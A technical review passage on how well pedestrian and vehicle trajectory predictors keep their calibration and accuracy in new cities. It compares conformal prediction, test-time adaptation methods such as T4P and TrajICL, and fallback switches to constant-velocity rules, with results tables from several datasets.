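where $\Phi$ describes the new scene, $\Phi_i$ describes training scene $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the path there. Suppose 100 training scenes all have $\Phi_i=(1,0)$ and $p_i=0.5$. A new scene with the same features has a variance of $1/26$, whereas a scene with features $(0,1)$ has a variance of 1. This works only if the encoder gives unfamiliar scenes different features, and the network's spectral normalisation is meant to ensure that by limiting how much each layer can distort distances.

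SHIFT adds more driving rules and a separate estimate of how unpredictable each scene is. A language model translates rules such as stopping at red lights into short programs, which people check. The programs label which candidate paths obey the rules, and the predictor learns these labels before it trains on real futures.

When trained and tested on scenes from both cities, SHIFT had an expected calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for plain CoverNet. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If paths with a predicted probability of 70% occur 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.1.

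Changing cities still made the forecasts worse. In Singapore, SHIFT's final error was 7% higher when trained in Boston than when trained locally, and in Boston the model trained in Singapore did 17% worse than the local one. For the earlier method, the increases were 11% and 20%. SHIFT thus gave better forecasts in both cities, but its probabilities worsened almost as much as the earlier method's, with NLL rising by about 0.2 in Singapore and 0.35 in Boston for both. The cross-city comparison does not include calibration error, so it is unclear whether SHIFT became suitably less confident. On Shifts, the variance of a Gaussian process attached to HiVT was a poor detector of new cities, with an AUROC of 52.6%.

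Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, did measure calibration in new places. They studied pedestrian models that forecast each position as a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the forecast is right, the true position $v$ satisfies

$$P\big[(v-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)\le c\big]=1-e^{-c/2}.$$

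The regions within one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of true positions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced the NLL with a loss that compares the actual shares with the expected ones and adds a term for the error of the mean.

They argue that minimising NLL tends to produce regions that are too small or too large. In theory it shouldn't, because the expected NLL is lowest when $\Sigma$ equals the true scatter around $\mu$. The miscalibration more likely comes from overfitting, or from paths that do not follow a Gaussian, such as those at a fork.

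The table shows results for DSTIGCN, a recent pedestrian predictor, averaged over four ETH-UCY test sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated and actual shares at 100 confidence levels.

| Training loss | Calibration error, same place | Calibration error, new place | ADE, new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.109 | 0.196 | 0.62 m |
| Calibration loss | 0.056 | 0.152 | 0.66 m |

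The new loss halved the calibration error in familiar places but lowered it by only 22% in new ones, and it made calibration worse at one of the four new locations. The models tested in new places had trained on three datasets instead of part of one, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the smaller improvement. Good calibration in familiar places therefore does not ensure it elsewhere.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

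Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any existing predictor. An engineer sets aside $N$ calibration scenes that the predictor did not train on and calculates a score for each, such as

$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-f(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $\sigma$ its estimated uncertainty. For 90% coverage and $N=99$, the engineer takes the 90th smallest score, $q$, and reports the interval $f(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$ for each new scene. If the new scene is exchangeable with the calibration scenes, meaning that any order of the 100 scenes is equally likely, its score has an equal chance of every rank. The interval therefore contains the truth with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the predictor is.

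The guarantee is an average over scenes, so covariate shift alone can break it. Suppose 5% of calibration scenes are roundabouts, and the intervals contain the truth in 92% of other scenes but only 52% of roundabouts. Overall coverage is 90%. In a town where half the scenes are roundabouts, coverage falls to 72%, even though people behave the same way at each roundabout. Importance weights on the calibration scores could correct for this, but only if the engineer knows the density ratio and the calibration data include such roundabouts.

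Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, adjust $q$ during the drive instead. After each forecast, the program compares the share of misses so far, $\bar E$, with the accepted rate $\alpha$ and sets

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta(\bar E-\alpha),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Too many misses widen the next intervals, and too few narrow them. With a target of 90%, coverage for four predictors was between 72 and 83%, compared with 50 to 60% without the adjustment.

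For one of these predictors, LaneGCN, standard conformal prediction covered 40% of cases, compared with 75% for the adjusted method. This is weak evidence about distribution shift. Huang and colleagues used the original Argoverse dataset, with calibration and test scenes from the same two cities, so coverage should have stayed fairly close to 90%. The intervals covered about 50% before correction, and a correction aimed at 90% should have widened them. Something other than distribution shift, perhaps how the researchers counted coverage, probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

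The online method also has to observe each true path before it can update, and it targets only average coverage over the long run. If 5% of scenes are roundabouts, its intervals could miss the true path at every roundabout and still meet the 90% target by containing it in 95% of the other scenes.

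## Trials of adaptation and fallback at run time

A warning does not correct the forecast. The car can slow down, and its software can also adapt the predictor to the new surroundings or fall back on a simpler forecast. Researchers have tested adaptation and fallback on recorded data, mostly by training a predictor on one dataset and running it on another. These methods reduced average error by between a few per cent and more than two-thirds, with the largest reductions where the unadapted predictor had performed worst.

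### Labels that arrive a few seconds late

A trajectory predictor can get labels for its forecasts at run time, unlike an image classifier, whose photographs come without correct answers. Three seconds after the software forecasts a cyclist's next three seconds, the car's tracker has recorded where she went. With a forecast horizon of $h$ seconds, the software can at time $t$ train on the pair $(x_{t-h},\,y_{t-h})$, which is the input it had $h$ seconds ago and the path that followed. These labels require only a tracker, whereas asking an expert for help, as AdaRIP does in simulation, requires the expert to be paying attention. Because the labels record outcomes, training on them can also correct for a conditional shift, such as the change in left-turn customs between Boston and Pittsburgh.

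The labels also have weaknesses. The software has to wait for them, as a monitor of prediction errors does, and its first examples all come from one street. Road users who move out of range or behind a lorry leave incomplete labels, so slow and nearby ones are probably over-represented. Tracking errors also become label errors. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians as they pass each other, it joins one person's past to the other's future. Under squared error, one such 3-metre mistake counts 100 times as much as an ordinary 30-centimetre error.

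In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that update parameters during use, methods that train a model to adapt quickly (meta-learning), and methods that keep a memory of earlier paths.

### Updating the whole network in T4P

Earlier methods mostly updated only the last layer, because a handful of recent examples can ruin what the deeper layers have learned. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *T4P*, added a task that makes it safer to update every layer. The method works as follows:

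1. Before deployment, train the network both to forecast paths and to fill in hidden parts of a scene. The program hides the future of some road users, the past of the others, and a random part of the lanes.
2. In the new place, wait until a full forecast horizon has passed, so that the recording contains a complete past and future.
3. Calculate both losses on that recording and update all the layers.
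4. Forecast the current scene with the updated network.

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forecast}}+\mathcal L_{\text{past}}+\mathcal L_{\text{future}}+0.35\,\mathcal L_{\text{lanes}},$$

where the first term is a best-of-six loss and the others are squared errors on the hidden parts. To fill in the path of a car in a queue, the network has to use the paths of the cars around it and the shape of the lane. One recording therefore provides more training material than the forecast alone. But the program can check a hidden future only once it has happened, so this task has the same delay.

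A test on a network trained on nuScenes and adapted to Lyft's dataset, which contains recordings from Palo Alto, shows why the extra task matters. Without adaptation, the network's minADE$_6$ was 1.108 metres. With the forecasting loss alone, updating the decoder lowered it to 0.864 metres, while updating all the layers lowered it only to 0.942. With both losses, updating all the layers worked better, lowering it to 0.776 metres, compared with 0.859 for the decoder.

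T4P also stores a token for each road user, a list of 128 numbers that the network receives along with that road user's path. A newly detected cyclist starts with the average token for cyclists. Each update adjusts both the network and her token, but the token's learning rate is 50 times as high, so it can quickly come to reflect that she rides fast or keeps close to the kerb. At the end of a scene, the program averages the tokens for each class and uses the averages as starting values in the next scene.

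In the same test, updating the network without individual tokens gave an error of 0.932 metres, so the tokens accounted for nearly half of the total improvement. They help only with road users who stay in view, because a token cannot change until the program has observed its road user for a full forecast horizon. This is too late for a child who runs out from behind a van. The benefit of the tokens shrank when Park and colleagues shortened the scenes. If the tracker loses a road user and assigns a new identity, the token starts again from the class average.

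### Results across four datasets

The table gives minADE$_6$ in metres for three-second forecasts, before and after adaptation. INTERACTION, a dataset of interactive driving scenes from several countries, was used only for training because its recordings are too short to supply delayed labels.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Lyft | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 1.047 → 0.537 | 1.391 → 0.391 | 0.458 → 0.259 |
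| nuScenes | – | 0.233 → 0.155 | 0.431 → 0.336 |
| Lyft | 0.484 → 0.357 | – | 0.621 → 0.515 |
| Waymo | 0.382 → 0.323 | 0.191 → 0.155 | – |

The average error fell from 0.582 to 0.336 metres. A method that uses a variant of the Kalman filter to update only the last layer reached 0.502. Over six seconds the gains were smaller, between 12 and 31% in the four tests. Park and colleagues write that their method, T4P, beat the alternatives in every scenario, but their supplement shows that a meta-learning method had a lower error on the shift from Lyft to Waymo, 0.414 metres compared with T4P's 0.515.

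It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting for distribution shift. Learning an individual driver's habits should also help in a familiar city, but the published tests do not include one. They also lack a network trained on the test dataset, which would show how much error could still be removed. The averages cover whole test runs, during which the program carries what it has learned from one scene to the next, so they are a poor measure of its accuracy in the first few seconds in a new place.

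The method is fast enough for a car with a powerful graphics card. Data arrive ten times a second in the three-second setting, and T4P kept up even when it updated at every opportunity, with an error of 0.39 metres. Updating at every twentieth opportunity raised the speed to 24 frames per second and the error to 0.81 metres. The Kalman-filter method managed 3.3 frames per second with an error of 0.75. (These errors match the test from INTERACTION to Lyft, although the paper labels the comparison as nuScenes.)

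### Forgetting the old place

A network that has adapted to Lyft may have become worse at nuScenes. Park and colleagues do not test this, although it matters for a car that crosses a city boundary twice a day. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) describes current forecasters as poor at retaining earlier skills when they learn from a data stream that they see only once. Methods that protect those skills can slow the learning of new ones. One remedy is to keep training on stored examples from earlier places, which takes extra memory and computing time.

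For a fleet, a simpler precaution would be to keep the original parameters and restore them when the car leaves the area. That avoids permanent forgetting but discards what the network has learned, unless the software stores separate parameters for each area. It also doesn't prevent forgetting within one drive. After ten minutes on a motorway, the recent labels contain no pedestrians, so the network may have become worse at forecasting them by the time the car exits.

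### Training a model to adapt quickly

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, made the last layer adjustable and trained the rest of the network around it. The network turns the input into features $\Phi$, and the forecast of the next movement is $\Phi w$. The program keeps an estimate of $w$ and a covariance matrix $S$ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. When it observes the actual movement $y$, it updates

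$$w\leftarrow w+K\,(y-\Phi w),\qquad K=S\Phi^{\mathsf T}\big(\Phi S\Phi^{\mathsf T}+\Sigma\big)^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the network's estimate of how unpredictable the movement is. Suppose there is a single feature equal to 1, and the model expects a pedestrian to move 0.5 metres in the next step, but she moves 0.7. If $S$ and $\Sigma$ are equal, $K$ is one half and the next forecast becomes 0.6 metres. If $\Sigma$ is nine times $S$, $K$ is one tenth and the forecast becomes only 0.52, because the surprise was probably chance.

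During training, the program performs these updates on recorded sequences and minimises the NLL of the resulting forecasts. This is still maximum-likelihood training, but it now favours features that allow fast correction. Each update needs only the next observed position, so it can happen within a fraction of a second instead of after the whole forecast horizon. But the program learns nothing directly from errors several seconds ahead.

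Ivanovic and colleagues trained on one ETH-UCY location at a time and tested on the other four. The average ADE over these 20 transfers was 0.59 metres, compared with 0.96 for T-GNN, an earlier method for new locations. Most of that difference came from the new architecture, which reached 0.63 metres without adaptation. Ivanovic and colleagues report far larger gains from adaptation when each person was observed for longer. Between one pair of locations, adaptation then reduced the median error by more than 90%, compared with 40% for ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced the error for the same pair by only 7% with the usual eight observed positions.

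They also moved a model from nuScenes to Lyft, where 200 samples were enough for it to overtake fine-tuning the entire network. Part of this shift was artificial because nuScenes has two time steps per second and Lyft has ten, which made the unadapted forecasts overshoot. The model corrected this after half a second of observation, but an engineer who knew the frame rate could have resampled the data beforehand.

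When Park and colleagues built the same kind of layer into their own network, its average error without adaptation was 1.410 metres, compared with 0.582 for an ordinary network that did not adapt. Adaptation reduced the error to 0.601 metres, recovering most of the accuracy lost by changing the layer.

### Borrowing the paths of earlier pedestrians

*Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025) introduces TrajICL, a method that avoids forgetting by leaving the network's parameters unchanged. It gives the network extra input, a few complete paths that other people have taken in the same place. If several people have just stepped onto an escalator, their paths show where it is and which way it runs, without a map.

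The program scores each stored path by its similarity to the pedestrian's own recent path,

$$\text{similarity}=r\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_p}\right)+r\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_v}\right),$$

where $d_p$ and $d_v$ are the mean squared differences in position and velocity, and $r$ rescales each term to between −1 and 1. It makes a first forecast with the most similar paths. Then it searches again, this time comparing stored futures with the forecast as well, and makes the final forecast with the new selection. The second search lowered the final error by 7 to 13%.

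Fujii and colleagues trained the network only on MOTSynth, a set of computer-generated street videos. In each test scene, the first 80% of people to appear supplied the stored paths and the last 20% were the test cases. The fine-tuned networks in the comparison learned from the same 80%. The table gives minFDE$_{20}$, in pixels for the first three datasets and metres for the others. The last two columns give the results when both methods had only 10% of the stored paths.

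| Dataset | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | TrajICL | Fine-tuning, 10% | TrajICL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRDB, image positions | 3.32 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 3.24 |
| WildTrack | 36.3 | 34.5 | 28.3 | 39.4 | 35.0 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset | 18.9 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| JTA | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| JRDB, ground positions | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.21 | – | – |

With the full set of stored paths, fine-tuning had a lower final error than TrajICL on three of the five datasets. Fujii and colleagues claim that TrajICL beat fine-tuning on the Stanford Drone Dataset, but their own figures contradict this. The case for TrajICL is stronger when data are scarce. With 10% of the paths, it beat full fine-tuning on all four datasets tested, and on two of them fine-tuning was worse than no adaptation.

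The largest improvement, on JTA, is the least informative about real streets. JTA is itself computer-generated, and part of the shift may be a change of units, because JTA's positions are in metres and MOTSynth's are in pixels.

TrajICL suits a fixed camera or a robot that works in one building. A car entering a street for the first time has no stored paths there, unless other cars in the fleet share theirs. Stored paths also go out of date. If workers close a pavement at noon, the paths stored that morning still run through the closed section. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs more computation as the number of examples rises.

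### Adapting without the outcomes

Some methods use only the observed parts of paths from the new place. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN*, train a predictor on labelled paths from one ETH-UCY location and unlabelled 3.2-second tracks from the others. They train a second network, the discriminator, to identify a scene's location from the predictor's internal features. They train the predictor to forecast well while making the discriminator's task as hard as possible, which makes its features similar across locations. Additional loss terms directly reduce statistical differences between the features.

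Over the same 20 transfers, the average ADE was 0.42 metres, compared with 0.66 for T-GNN. Aligning the features accounted for most of the gain, lowering the error from 0.62 to 0.47 metres. The 0.42 is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best result from several settings that Jiang and colleagues tried, and some of the others gave errors of up to 0.49. It also can't be compared with the 0.59 that Ivanovic and colleagues reported, because they measured an error of 0.96 for T-GNN, not 0.66, on what is nominally the same test.

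Aligning the features is reasonable under covariate shift, but under conditional shift it can make the network represent two places the same way even though people behave differently in them. It also requires retraining for each destination, so it is more useful for preparing for a known place than for adapting during a drive.

### Switching to a simple rule

None of these methods helps much in the first seconds. A fallback can act immediately if the software can detect when it is needed. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined a neural network with a rule that predicts constant velocity for every vehicle. A switch scores both forecasts and outputs the higher-scoring one.

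The switch learns while the network is still in training. For each scene, the program compares both forecasts with the recorded path and minimises

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_{\text{better}}-R_{\text{worse}})}},$$

where $R$ is the switch's score for a forecast. (The paper names a different function, which would make the loss infinite whenever the scores were in the wrong order.) A half-trained network makes many bad forecasts, so the switch sees plenty of examples in which the simple rule is better. A fully trained network would supply few of them on familiar roads.

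The table gives minADE in metres with MTR as the network, which Li and colleagues trained by NLL.

| Forecast | Waymo → Argoverse | Argoverse → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MTR trained on the other dataset | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch based on disagreement among three networks | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned switch | 3.05 | 4.41 |

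From Waymo to Argoverse, the constant-velocity forecast had less than half the network's error, although it makes one guess and the network makes six. From Argoverse to Waymo, the network was better. The paper's text reverses these two directions. The learned switch beat both forecasts in each direction, but from Waymo to Argoverse it was only 7% better than always assuming constant velocity. The switch based on disagreement did worse than always using the better of the two forecasts. Using Wayformer as the network gave nearly the same results.

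The network's error was about 17 times that of a network trained on Argoverse, whereas Yao and colleagues found that error less than doubled between Argoverse 2 and Waymo after they had matched the inputs. A mismatch in data format or preparation may therefore have contributed, and a switch is an inefficient way to correct that. On familiar data, the switch made the forecasts slightly worse because it sometimes rejected good ones.

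An average also doesn't show where the rule is dangerous. On an unfamiliar roundabout, constant velocity predicts that every car will drive across the central island. A rule that follows the lane would be better there, and Li and colleagues mention such rules as a possible extension. The switch also shares the network's encoder, so if the encoder misrepresents a scene, both the switch and the network's prediction can be wrong. A separate detector could decide when to switch, but one like that of De Vita and colleagues, with an AUROC of 71%, would often choose wrongly.

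The driving simulator *Apollo World* (2026) instead checks the forecasts. Before it moves a simulated road user, it tests whether the predicted response would cause a collision, leave the road or stall the traffic. If so, a planner proposes a replacement that must pass the same tests, and the network takes over again once its predictions pass. These checks would catch a path across the island but not a plausible but wrong path, such as one in which a towed pickup swings back into line. The simulated road user also follows the replacement path, which a real driver may not do.

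Simple rules can also beat networks at planning. In *Mosaic* (2026), a rule-based planner scored 41.2 on the interPlan benchmark, compared with 37.0 and 24.7 for two learned planners. *Mosaic* combines one of the learned planners with the rule-based one and makes an emergency stop if neither produces an acceptable path. A predictor has no equivalent last resort, because forecasting that a bus will stop can cause a crash, and so can forecasting that it will drive on.

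### Adaptation or broader training data

Developers could also train predictors on data from more places before deployment. None of these trials measures what adaptation adds to a predictor trained on a broad mix of real datasets. Ivanovic and colleagues leave that experiment to future work and expect that more varied training data would improve their method.

A rough comparison of the T4P results suggests that choosing a more suitable training dataset reduced error more than adapting a network trained on an unsuitable one. On Lyft, the network trained on INTERACTION had an error of 0.391 metres after adaptation, about twice the 0.191 metres of the unadapted network trained on Waymo. On nuScenes, the errors were 0.537 and 0.382 metres. When the networks were tested on Waymo, however, the adapted INTERACTION network did best.

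Adaptation also helped less when the network started out more accurate. It removed 43 to 72% of the error for the networks trained on INTERACTION, but only 15 to 19% for those trained on Waymo. A network trained on many datasets might benefit even less, though it would still have to learn local customs and individual habits. Researchers could test this by training a network on all but one of the available datasets, then running it on the remaining one with and without adaptation and reporting the error for each second since arrival.
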